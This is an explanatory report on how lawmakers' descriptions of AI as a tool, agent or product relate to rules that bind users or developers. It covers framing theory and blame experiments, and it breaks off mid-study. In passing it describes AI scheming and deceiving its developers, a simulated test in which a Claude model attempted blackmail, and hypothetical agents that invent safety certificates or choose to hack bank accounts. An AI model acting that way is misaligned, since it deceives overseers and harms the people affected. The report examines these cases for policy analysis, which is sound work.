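# How lawmakers' descriptions of AI as a tool or an agent relate to the rules they write

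## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Legislators who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) also describe it in speeches, hearings and the definitions at the front of their bills. Some describe a neutral tool that does good or harm depending on who uses it. Others describe something with tendencies of its own, which may deceive the people who built it or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. They have many occasions to describe it, since American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

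A plausible claim is that lawmakers who call AI a tool write use-based rules, while those who see tendencies in the system itself write developer obligations. Use-based rules apply according to what someone does with AI, and they usually bind the user or the deployer (the person or organisation that puts a system to work). Developer obligations are duties on the company that builds a model, whatever anyone later uses it for. If the harm depends on the user, it makes sense to deter the user and leave the developer alone. If the harm comes from a tendency that the model acquired in training, the tendency is there before the first customer uses the model, and the developer has the best chance of finding it. A ban on misuse would not cover that harm, because it can occur without anyone misusing the model.

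The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that descriptions of AI as a tool appear alongside use-based rules more often than chance would explain, as do descriptions of AI's tendencies alongside duties on developers. The stronger version is that the description partly causes the rule, so the same lawmaker would have written a different rule if they had pictured AI differently. A correlation could exist without the stronger version being true. A senator who already wants to spare developers has good reason to call AI a tool, in which case the preferred rule produces the description. Or the harm a lawmaker has in mind may shape both. Someone worried about forged photographs of a candidate focuses on the forger, calls AI the forger's tool and writes a rule against forging. Someone worried about a model escaping its operators' control focuses on the model, describes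 its tendencies and writes duties for its developers. Neither lawmaker needs to have derived the rule from the description.

### Tool, agent and product

A tool frame describes AI as a neutral instrument whose effects depend on the person using it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, used this frame to reverse one of its own decisions. In December 2024 it had barred the company Rytr from selling an AI service that wrote customer reviews. It set that order aside on 22 December 2025, as Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* records. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts an objection that Andrew Ferguson, by then the chairman, had made in dissent. He argued that the case against Rytr would equally condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers" or anything else a person might use to produce a false advertisement.

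An agent frame describes AI as having dispositions, or standing tendencies to behave in certain ways, so that it may act in ways no user asked for. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used one in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that would require developers of the largest models to take part in federal testing before deployment or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The tests should look for incidents including "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as an AI system trying to deceive its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, similarly refers to a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer".

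A product frame describes AI as a manufactured good that can be defective and whose maker is responsible for the defect. Hawley has used this frame too. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, he compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and asked why people shouldn't be able to sue the maker of the AI if the parents can sue the maker of the car. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced that bill on 29 September 2025, the same day as the bill on scheming. Because one lawmaker can use more than one frame, a frame belongs to a statement or a text, and lawmakers can't be sorted into a tool party and an agent party.

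Lawmakers who treat AI as a product can put duties on its makers without claiming that the machine has tendencies. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), the Durbin–Hawley bill, would make a developer liable for a product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A chatbot that lies unprompted would then raise the same legal question as a wheel that comes off, and a court would not have to decide whether the chatbot has aims. Some courts are already moving this way without the bill. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim based on design defects proceed against a chatbot's developer over a boy's suicide.

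This complicates the claim, because a duty on developers does not by itself show that the lawmakers who wrote it believe machines have dispositions. Treating product language as agent language will make the claim look stronger than it is, and treating it as tool language will create artificial exceptions.

### The neutral tool and its critics

The idea that tools are neutral is much older than AI, and in AI policy its usual illustration is the hammer. Jennifer Huddleston, then policy counsel at NetChoice, an industry group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, made this argument in *AI Is a Tool, Not a Villain*, published in RealClearPolicy in October 2022. Huddleston wrote that anyone can abuse a hammer, but "we don't outlaw hammers"; the law forbids hurting people with them. By this argument, theft committed with a computer is still theft, and laws against discrimination in housing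 and hiring still apply when an algorithm sorts applicants, so existing law already covers much of what critics of AI fear.

This is a good argument against banning AI, but it doesn't show that makers should have no duties, because a rule can bind a maker without outlawing the product. A company whose hammer heads fly off in ordinary use is responsible for the defect. The hammer is also a convenient example, because dynamite is a tool too, and governments license its manufacturers.

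The political theorist Langdon Winner had attacked the premise itself in 1980, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* One of his examples was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California had developed from the late 1940s. The machine cost more than $50,000 and paid for itself only on large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, although the harvest grew, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Plant breeders produced tomatoes that were tough enough to survive the handling but less tasty. Nobody had misused the harvester, and in Winner's telling nobody had plotted against small farmers or farmhands; the machine worked as its designers intended, and its size and price favoured large growers.

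Winner thus rejected neutrality without claiming that the harvester had tendencies of its own. The case does not fit the product frame well either, because the machine was not defective. The example shows that "AI is not a neutral tool" is a broader claim than "AI has tendencies of its own", so a lawmaker may accept the first while denying the second.

### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" causes more confusion than "tool". In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American summary of this body of law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. The *Restatement* said in 2006 that computer programs cannot be agents in this sense and are, "at present", only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some scholars disagree, but even if their view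 prevailed, the legal sense would tend to make the user responsible, because principals answer for what their agents do. However, Kolt cites an objection by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman: a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, so the doctrine would not make the user liable when a machine strays from its instructions.

In the software industry, an AI agent is a product that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Kolt uses the term in this sense, giving the example of a user who tells such a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months and leaves it to work out how. Kolt writes that earlier language models were tools, whereas AI agents are "actors". But this contrast concerns how much a person hands over to the software. A lawmaker can still call a shopping bot a tool, and a chatbot that only types replies may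 be disposed to flatter or deceive. The phrase "AI agent" in a bill is therefore not evidence of an agent frame.

The claim depends on the remaining sense of "agent", a thing with dispositions. An agent in this sense need not be conscious, blameworthy or a legal person, and Kolt also sets all three aside.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises governments for legislating "as if AI were a tool, when it increasingly functions as an actor". It calls this mistake an analogy trap, in which policymakers put AI in a familiar category, such as product, platform or infrastructure, and adopt the rules that go with it. This is a strong form of the causal claim, but the paper supports it mostly by matching existing laws to analogies, which cannot show whether the analogy or the law came first. The word "actor" also adds another idea, that of a centre of power,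 such as a system that screens job applicants or decides loans. A loan program can hold such power while doing exactly what the bank asked. The paper's main recommendation is checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems, rather than more duties for developers.

### Whom a rule binds, and when

A policy instrument is the legal means a government picks, such as a ban, a licence, a disclosure duty or a right to sue. Curl and Rozenshtein sort these instruments by where they apply along a seven-stage chain from chip manufacturers to end users, and by whether they aim to prevent harm or respond to it. The stages that matter most here are developers, deployers and users.

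Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a bank and sends them to pensioners, some of whom pay. One company trained the underlying model and another built the chatbot on it. Each kind of instrument would lead to a different rule.

| Who is bound | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | A ban on using AI to pose as a bank, which applies even if nobody pays | Prosecution for fraud; a suit by the victims against the swindler |
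| Deployer | A duty to check customers' identities and block bulk messages in a bank's name | A duty to report the incident; damages if the chatbot's design made the fraud easy |
| Developer | A duty to test whether the model will write such messages, and to add safeguards before release | Damages for releasing the model without reasonable safeguards |

Prosecuting the swindler requires no new law, and the current White House would largely stop there. Its legislative framework would keep states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, dates the framework to 20 March 2026. States could still enforce their general laws against fraud, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary*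 notes. A state could therefore prosecute the swindler for the messages but could not punish the developer for them.

Some practical reasons to prefer one row of the table to another don't depend on any view of what AI is. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that rules become less precise the further they are from the final use. A developer who removes a model's ability to write phishing emails also damages its ability to write honest marketing copy, while a deployer can see more of the context. But a swindler may be anonymous or abroad, so rules on users may be hard to enforce. Lawyers often ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that this may be the user for deliberate misuse, and the developer and the deployer for unpredictable failures. This reasoning is a serious rival to the causal claim, because it predicts much the same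 pairs of harm and rule even if lawmakers' descriptions of AI have no effect.

Treating AI as a tool does not free its supplier from all liability. In the Rytr order, the FTC listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception: it provided the deceptive material itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knew or had reason to know what the customer would do. Rytr avoided liability because the commissioners found none of these in the complaint, which showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews but did not allege that anyone had published them. A pencil seller who knew of a buyer's fraud could be liable under the same test.

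In other cases there is no swindler. A shop might tell an AI agent to raise sales, and the agent might invent a safety certificate for a child's car seat without anyone at the shop requesting or noticing it. Fraud normally requires a person who meant to deceive, and here there may be none. The agent frame seems useful in this kind of case, and duties on the developer look most natural. Yet a legislature can deal with part of the problem without addressing the machine's tendencies. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously.

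### Sorting the cases

Testing the claim requires identifying the frame from the description and the instrument from the duty, separately. Inferring an agent frame from a developer obligation would make the claim true by definition. Counting words is not enough, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an AI system as a "model, program, or tool" even though it also describes machines that scheme. Labels for people need the same care, because the AI LEAD Act's definition of "deployer" includes someone who uses a system for personal purposes. The swindler would therefore be a deployer under that Act, though a user in the ordinary sense.

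The table below has a cell for each combination of frame and rule type. A bill that contains both use-based rules and developer obligations goes in two cells. A right to sue the company that built the model counts as a developer obligation, even when a customer's misuse prompts the suit. The claim predicts that the tool frame will mostly appear with use-based rules and the agent frame with developer obligations, so the reverse pairings count as mismatches. The product frame has its own row because the claim makes no prediction about it.

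| | Use-based rule | Developer obligation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool frame** | | |
| **Agent frame** | | |
| **Product frame** | | |

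## What theories of problem framing predict

Political scientists debated how descriptions of a problem relate to laws well before the first AI bills. Some hold that the way lawmakers describe a problem steers them towards certain rules. Others hold that people often start with a rule, then look for a problem and a description that suit it. Applied to AI, these theories differ on which frames and rules should commonly appear together, and on whether the frame influences the rule at all.

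### Stone's causal stories

People put up with many bad conditions for years without asking the government to act. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that such a condition becomes a political problem once people believe that humans caused it and could have acted differently. A causal story is an account of who or what caused a harm and whether anyone meant it, and it implies who should remedy the harm.

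Stone sorted these stories by whether someone was guiding the action that led to the harm and whether anyone intended the result, which gives four kinds of cause. The table shows an AI harm for each.

| | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | *Intentional*: a swindler uses a chatbot to cheat pensioners. The user is to blame. | *Inadvertent*: a hospital ranks patients with a program that learned from past spending, so patients on whom doctors spent little rank as less ill. The hospital or the developer was careless. |
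| **Unguided action** | *Mechanical*: a company tunes a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and it keeps a teenager up every night. The company is to blame. | *Accidental*: lightning corrupts a medical program's memory and it prints a wrong dose. Nobody is to blame. |

The mechanical cell suits AI well. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* quotes Stone's later definition, from 2002, which covers things without a will that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce particular results. One of its examples is Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. A person made the mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

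The same harm, caused by the same software, can go in any of the four cells, depending on who tells the story. When the shop's AI agent invented a safety certificate for a child's car seat, the developer might call it a freak output that no test could have caught, which makes it an accident with nobody to blame. A consumer group might reply that the agent did what the developer trained it to do, which was make sales, so the cause is mechanical and the developer should pay. A prosecutor who finds an email in which the shop's owner jokes about the certificates can argue that the cause was intentional and the shop is guilty. If the owner merely never read the listings, or the developer skipped a simple test, the cause is inadvertent.

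One of Stone's examples is a dispute over an ordinary tool, the car. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that car makers had skimped on safety in their designs, at a time when people usually blamed crashes on bad luck and reckless drivers. Congress passed a law on vehicle safety standards the following year. Blame moved from drivers to manufacturers without anyone having to think that cars had aims of their own.

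The agent frame fits awkwardly into this scheme. Stone listed machines that run amok as accidents, along with earthquakes and bad weather. On that reading, a lawmaker who says that a model deceived its operators of its own accord has described something like a natural disaster, for which the developer is not to blame. To justify an obligation on the developer, the lawmaker must add that the developer trained the tendency into the model or should have found it. Otherwise, a defendant could argue that the model acted on its own, a defense that California's AB 316 seems meant to block.

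Stone's theory predicts that rules will depend on the story lawmakers tell about what caused a problem, and that their description of the machine will matter only where it changes that story. Developer obligations should be common in bills whose sponsors attribute the problem to how a company built, tuned or neglected an AI system, whether they call the system a tool, a product or an agent. Stone also thought that people use causal stories strategically. People who stand to lose from regulation try to present the problem as accidental, while their opponents try to present it as intended. So the theory doesn't require that people believe the stories they tell, or that the story came before the rule.

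Policy doesn't always follow the story told about a problem, either. *Measles, Media and Memory* applied Stone's scheme to American newspaper coverage of measles after the vaccine arrived. Journalists at first treated the disease as an accident of nature. Later they blamed people who did not understand vaccination and officials who had cut budgets without foreseeing the result, and later still they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associated the inadvertent story with liberals and the intentional story with conservatives, so by her scheme the coverage drifted in a conservative direction. Vaccination policy moved the other way, with a larger federal role and wider local powers to require the vaccine. Lawmakers may have told different stories from journalists, but the case is a reason to be careful about inferring rules from how people describe a problem.

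### Frames that contain a remedy

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave a broader account for the study of news. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong they did, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not contain all four parts.

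In a complete agent frame, models deceive the people who test them, training produced the tendency, releasing such a model unexamined is reckless, and the government should examine it first. In a complete tool frame, criminals use chatbots to commit fraud, they deserve punishment, and the police should catch them. Entman's account predicts that the parts of each frame will appear together in speeches and bills.

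Framing theory also predicts what lawmakers will leave out. Entman thought that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. He observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later, and hardly anyone argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. If AI frames work in the same way, lawmakers who call AI a tool will seldom mention testing models before release, even to argue against it.

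Entman's definition includes the remedy in the frame, so anyone testing the claim has to leave the remedy out when classifying descriptions. Entman also called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", meaning that it shows which interests won the contest to shape the text. A description at the front of a bill may likewise show who won the argument over drafting, rather than what its sponsor first thought.

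People's descriptions of AI may also vary independently of the policies they want. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) analysed public texts and interviews with technology professionals and found three separate framing debates about AI, over how people create it, what kind of mind it has, and whether to slow or speed up its development. In the debate about mind, descriptions range from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. If the debates about mind and speed are separate, some people who call AI a tool will want strict limits on its makers, and some who call it a colleague will want more of it sooner.

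### The image of the people a rule binds

How lawmakers picture an AI system may affect the rules they write less than how they picture the people around it. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argued that a group's popular image influences which policy tools governments use on it and how they justify them. They classified groups by both image and political power. Veterans are powerful and well regarded, children are weak and well regarded, the rich are powerful and resented, and drug addicts are weak and despised. Politicians gain by giving benefits to groups like veterans and by punishing groups like drug addicts, who can't retaliate. For groups that are powerful but resented, politicians are drawn to burdens that sound heavy but turn out to be light.

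The predictions for AI do not depend on any view of what AI is. People who use image generators to make sexual images of schoolgirls will face criminal bans, because nobody will defend them. Developers have money and lobbyists, so their treatment will depend on their reputation. They will get subsidies and voluntary standards if voters see them as the country's champions against China, but statutory duties if voters see them as reckless billionaires. Those duties will be heavily publicized and may have many exemptions. A lawmaker could regard AI as just a tool and still impose duties on developers because constituents distrust the companies.

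Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, found 111 empirical applications of this theory from 1993 to 2013. That count is better evidence that the theory is popular than that it is correct. In *Social Construction (Continued)*, an exchange with Schneider and Ingram, Robert Lieberman called their account "circular". They replied that they wanted to understand how a group's image shapes policy, and how policy then shapes what citizens think and whether they take part in politics. Causation in both directions is plausible. For example, a law that makes developers report dangerous incidents will produce such reports, and voters who read them will trust developers less. But if causation runs both ways, comparing descriptions and rules at a single date can't show which produced the other.

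*Beyond Deservingness*, a study of how Congress discussed poverty, compared the Great Society years of 1964 to 1968 with the years from 1981 to 1996. It connected the very different policies of the two periods to how politicians framed the causes of poverty and the poor themselves. The evidence concerns lawmakers, the group this report is about, and it fits both Stone's theory and Schneider and Ingram's. But the periods also differed in their budgets, their economies and the parties in power, any of which could have changed both the framing and the policies.

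### When the rule comes first

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that a policy proposal can exist before the problem it is used to address. He described problems, proposals and political conditions as three streams that develop largely independently. Specialists work on proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power has a use for them. When an alarming event or a new administration creates a brief opportunity, an advocate attaches an existing proposal to the problem of the moment. On this account, a description of AI helps the advocate connect the two. The theory would predict that a rule stays the same while the problems attached to it change. Age checks are a possible example, since American legislators have proposed them for pornography sites, then for social media, then for chatbots.

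Kingdon's advocates are individuals with a cause. Research on emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute, added organised groups that depend on a particular policy instrument. Voß (2007), in *Innovation processes in governance*, traced emissions trading from American air-pollution policy to the European Union's climate policy and found that it developed partly independently of the problems it was meant to solve. Voß and Simons (2014), in *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation*, call the people and practices that cultivate an instrument an "instrument constituency". The instrument offers these people the prospect of results for the public and positions for themselves. They need not agree about much else, and Voß and Simons argue that they are held together mainly by "the entanglement of practices". Such groups can last, and *Who Built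 Emissions Trading?*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses membership records of the International Emissions Trading Association from 2002 to 2025 to examine how business networks helped to build and stabilise emissions trading.

AI rules have potential constituencies too. Compulsory testing would bring customers to firms that test models, and a right to sue developers would bring clients to lawyers who represent injured people. The testing firms have reason to emphasize hidden tendencies, which tests are meant to find, while the lawyers have reason to talk about defects, because courts are used to handling defect claims. Both groups may be sincere. Testers who look for deception in models every day, for example, will see a lot of it. But if lawmakers take their language from such groups, the agent frame will appear alongside testing duties, and the product frame alongside rights to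 sue, even though no lawmaker based either the frame or the rule on the other.

In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focus on how a policy's image interacts with its venue, the institution that has authority over it. A friendly congressional committee and federal agency first oversaw American nuclear power, which had an image of cheap energy and progress. Opponents who could not win there went to courts, state governments and other committees, where officials were more willing to see a danger. Each change of venue spread the image of nuclear power as dangerous, which drew in more institutions.

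On this theory, actors choose the committee or agency whose view of the issue favours them, and that choice affects both the description of AI and the rule. A commerce committee will tend to hear about innovation and markets. A judiciary committee deals with courts, so its members will tend to hear about victims and propose a right to sue. Durbin and Hawley, whose AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective AI, both sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee. That fits the prediction, but both are also lawyers and might have written the same bill on any committee.

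### The claim, premise by premise

The causal version of the claim needs five steps.

1. A lawmaker believes that AI is a neutral tool, or that it has dispositions, and says so sincerely.
2. That belief determines what the lawmaker takes to be the cause of a harm: the user in one case, the model in the other.
3. The cause of the harm shows who should have the duty to prevent it: the user in one case, the developer in the other.
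4. The lawmaker chooses an instrument that binds this party.
5. The instrument survives drafting, amendment and bargaining, and stands in the text.

Several of these predictions are doubtful. Stone's account of stories as weapons counts against the first, and her discussion of runaway machines counts against the second. The fifth is optimistic because legislators can vote for the same bill while disagreeing about what the problem is.

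The third step is the weakest, because a belief about what a thing is does not settle who can most easily prevent harm. The law makes manufacturers fit child-resistant caps on medicine bottles, even though a bottle has no tendencies, because fitting a cap is easier than having every parent keep constant watch. Dogs do have tendencies, some of them the result of breeding, yet the law mostly makes owners responsible for restraining them.

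A hypothetical example shows how little the description helps to decide who should deal with a fault. Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines. The developer could remove the fault for $2 million, or each deployer could block it with a filter for $500. If 10,000 deployers offer medical advice, the filters cost $5 million in total, so the developer should act. If only 100 do, the filters cost $50,000, so the deployers should act. The answer changes with the number of deployers, although the model and any true description of it stay the same.

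A defender of the claim can answer that dispositions do affect cost, because the developer is best placed to find a disposition that arose in training. This is a fair reply, but it relies on an added fact about who can detect the disposition. In other cases, the business using the AI may be better placed to prevent harm. Some dispositions may do harm only when a business gives an AI agent access to its bank account, and the cheapest precaution may then be for the business to withhold access.

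The third step also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that a share for the user leaves less for the developer. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, an article about lifestyle-related diseases, rejects this with the example of two independent assassins who both shoot a mayor. Either bullet alone would have killed the mayor, so each assassin is fully responsible. The article adds that people nonetheless tend to reason as if responsibility were limited, and Carro (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, reports that blaming a developer made people see the user as less of a cause. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, also distinguish between kinds of responsibility, which include causing an event, having a role that includes preventing it, being legally liable for it and being morally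 at fault for it. A model can cause a harm while a person or company has all the duties.

The claim could still be true, because it concerns what lawmakers do, and they may make the inference in the third step even though it is a poor one. If they do, their descriptions of AI affect the law, and some of those effects are mistakes. The weakness of the inference means only that nobody can assume the link exists just because it sounds logical.

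### Three tests

Scholars who study how ideas influence policy have faced this difficulty before. Yee's *The causal effects of ideas on policies* treats ideas as usually one partial cause among several. Campbell (2002) reviewed the research and concluded that scholars needed to specify better how ideas produce their effects. For AI, three observations would help distinguish the theories.

| | Description drives rule | Preferred rule drives description | Forum drives both |
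|---|---|---|---|
| **Which comes first?** | Lawmakers describe AI in a new way, then draft a new kind of rule | The rule exists first, often for an older problem | Both change after the issue reaches a new committee or agency |
| **Does the same lawmaker change both together?** | Yes | No: the description changes and the rule stays | Only on moving between forums |
| **Does a shock change frames before bills?** | Yes, and new kinds of bill follow | No: old bills return with new justifications | It depends on which forum takes up the shock |

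The order of events is the easiest of these to check, though it is also the one most easily misread. Public records show when a senator first described AI as scheming and when the senator introduced a bill, but a draft of the bill may have circulated among offices for a year before the speech.

Following one lawmaker over time avoids much of this, and it also removes the differences of party, state and temperament that confuse comparisons between lawmakers. Senator Hawley's two bills of 29 September 2025 use different frames, agent and product, yet both put obligations on developers. Two bills from one senator on one day are weak evidence, however. A better case would be a lawmaker who moved from the tool frame to the agent frame while worrying about the same harm. If the harm changed too, the new worry could explain both the new description and the new rule.

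A shock such as the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 helps test whether descriptions influence rules, because lawmakers did not choose its timing. But a bill takes months longer to prepare than a speech, so after any alarming event lawmakers will change how they talk before they change legislation, whether or not the talk has any influence. A sharper test compares lawmakers with each other, to see whether those who began to describe AI differently after the shock also went on to write a different kind of rule, while colleagues who kept their old descriptions did not.

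## Experiments on whether wording changes judgments about rules

Bills and speeches can show which descriptions of AI accompany which rules, but experiments can test whether the description affects which rules people want. Experimenters can randomly assign people to read about AI as either an agent or a tool. If the two groups then want different rules, the description probably caused the difference. If the causal claim is correct, people who read about AI as an agent will assign more responsibility to developers and less to users.

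Critics of human-like language expect nearly the opposite, that describing AI as an agent protects its developer. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects to the phrase "AI makes a decision" because it obscures the people who chose the data, the objectives and the thresholds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating machines as human-like, warns that companies might evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agents". Most of the relevant experiments asked people whom they held responsible, not whom a law should bind.

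### The artist and the algorithm

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and told the public that an algorithm had created it. A Paris art collective had in fact selected, printed and sold the picture, apparently using code put online by a 19-year-old programmer, who received none of the money.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this case. About 320 people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, each read one of two accounts of how a picture was made. One described the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and the other as an artist in its own right. Participants then rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 in rewards or fines among the humans.

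Agent wording raised the responsibility assigned to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and lowered the responsibility assigned to the artist who had used it. The test statistics imply modest effects of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the AI, 0.35 for the technologist and 0.4 for the artist. Agent wording also shifted money from the artist to the technologist. If the artist corresponds to a user and the technologist to a developer, these results match what the causal claim predicts and support it better than any other experiment does.

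This support is limited. Participants considered the artist the most responsible human under both descriptions, so the wording only narrowed the gap between the artist and the other people involved. The two accounts also differed in more than wording, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. In one, a human manipulated the AI, and in the other, the AI acted independently. Someone who reads that the artist did more of the work has good reason to hold the artist more responsible, whatever the wording. The result may therefore not apply to lawmakers who argue over whether AI is a tool, since they are often describing the same machine.

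### Changing only the grammar

Psychologists knew before the AI boom that grammar can affect blame. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people blamed a restaurant guest more, and held her liable for more money, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen, 2025) applied the idea to a chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose dangerous home remedy for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one.

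The 122 participants were students at the University of South Carolina. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended the cure. In the instrument version, the company had designed Dr. A.I., and the bad recommendation "was generated" by it. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100. Average ratings with agent and instrument wording were almost identical for the AI (50 and 49) and for the patients (43 and 42). The company averaged 72 with agent wording and 69 with instrument wording.

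A regression that allowed for participants' experience with AI gave a different result. Agent wording led participants to assign less responsibility to the company (p = 0.036), and it led those who knew little about AI to assign more to the AI. But the raw averages for the company point the other way, and because the regression includes an interaction between wording and experience, its coefficient for wording describes people at one level of experience, not the average reader. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agent wording generally makes people hold companies less responsible. The finding about experience may matter more for legislators, since many of them know as little about AI as the students did, although those who draft AI bills have usually had months of briefings.

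A stronger treatment is to give the machine a personality. In an experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 163 people read about an AI that had done something wrong, such as favouring high-status people in the queue for Covid vaccines. Some also read a description of the AI as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and owned a dog. They rated the AI as more at fault (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 2.4 without the personality). They also rated the company as slightly more at fault (6.0 against 5.6), though that difference could be due to chance.

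In the next experiment, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. This time they divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. Some of them read a version that described the AI as Tony, a fun-loving guitarist who could "make intentional decisions".

| Party | Share with a plain AI | Share with "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
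| The programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The AI's gain and the company's loss were each about a third of a standard deviation, and each only just passed a one-sided significance test. The combined share of blame for the company, its management team and the programmer fell from 83% to 79%. This small shift resembles the scapegoating that critics of human-like language fear, but the answer format may have produced some of it, because shares had to total 100% and any blame given to the AI had to come from another party. The company's rating did not fall when participants could rate each party freely. Responsibility in law is not a fixed total either, so the free ratings are probably the better guide to statutes.

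### The largest test of wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran the most thorough test so far. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. In one, the AI was the agent of its actions, with verbs such as "think" and "decide". In the other, people used the AI as an instrument, or it performed plainer actions such as producing an output. For example, where the first version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the second said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

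Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. For one set of questions, they read about harms and ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. The harms ranged from a student's wrong homework answer to a restaurant chatbot's bad allergy advice that nearly killed a customer. Hou and colleagues dropped people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants, 718 of whom had read one of the edited texts.

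The wording made no detectable difference to any of the three rankings. Each party's average rank moved by about a tenth of a place or less in every group. The data were about six to seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one (the Bayes factors were 6.67 for the user, 6.36 for the developer or deployer and 7.32 for the AI). Wording also made no detectable difference to fears of losing control over AI or to confidence in safety testing.

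This is fairly strong evidence against a large, immediate effect of wording on ordinary American readers. It doesn't rule out smaller effects, or effects that build up over years of hearing the same language. The rankings also group developers and deployers together, so they could not reveal a shift from one to the other. And the study tested only human-like language, which is one part of the agent frame. A lawmaker who warns that models deceive their testers is also making a factual claim about what the models do, and that claim would remain if the warning used different verbs.

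A fifth group in the same study, of 97 people, read articles that came closer to the agent frame in this fuller sense. The articles were unedited pieces about catastrophic risks, with passages on AI systems that might seek power and on a simulated test in which a Claude model attempted blackmail. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, while it rose slightly in the other four groups. But the share of responsibility for AI's harms that they assigned to users and developers hardly changed.

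The fall in confidence also complicates the claim because lawmakers who use the agent frame often propose compulsory tests before release, as Hawley and Blumenthal did. Vivid accounts of scheming machines may persuade people that the problem is serious but also make them doubt that tests would catch it. Some of those people might prefer a ban on the most capable systems, but the survey included no question about which law they wanted.

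Hou and colleagues also asked everyone to describe a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, before and after the reading. After reading the alarming articles, people used more human-like language in their descriptions. This suggests that worry about AI can lead people to describe it as an agent, rather than the other way round. But the second picture was different from the first, which could account for some of the change.

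### When the machine does more by itself

An AI system's actions affect blame much more than an author's wording does. Carro told 159 British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, the user asked only for money, the AI chose to get it by hacking, and the developer had skipped the tests.

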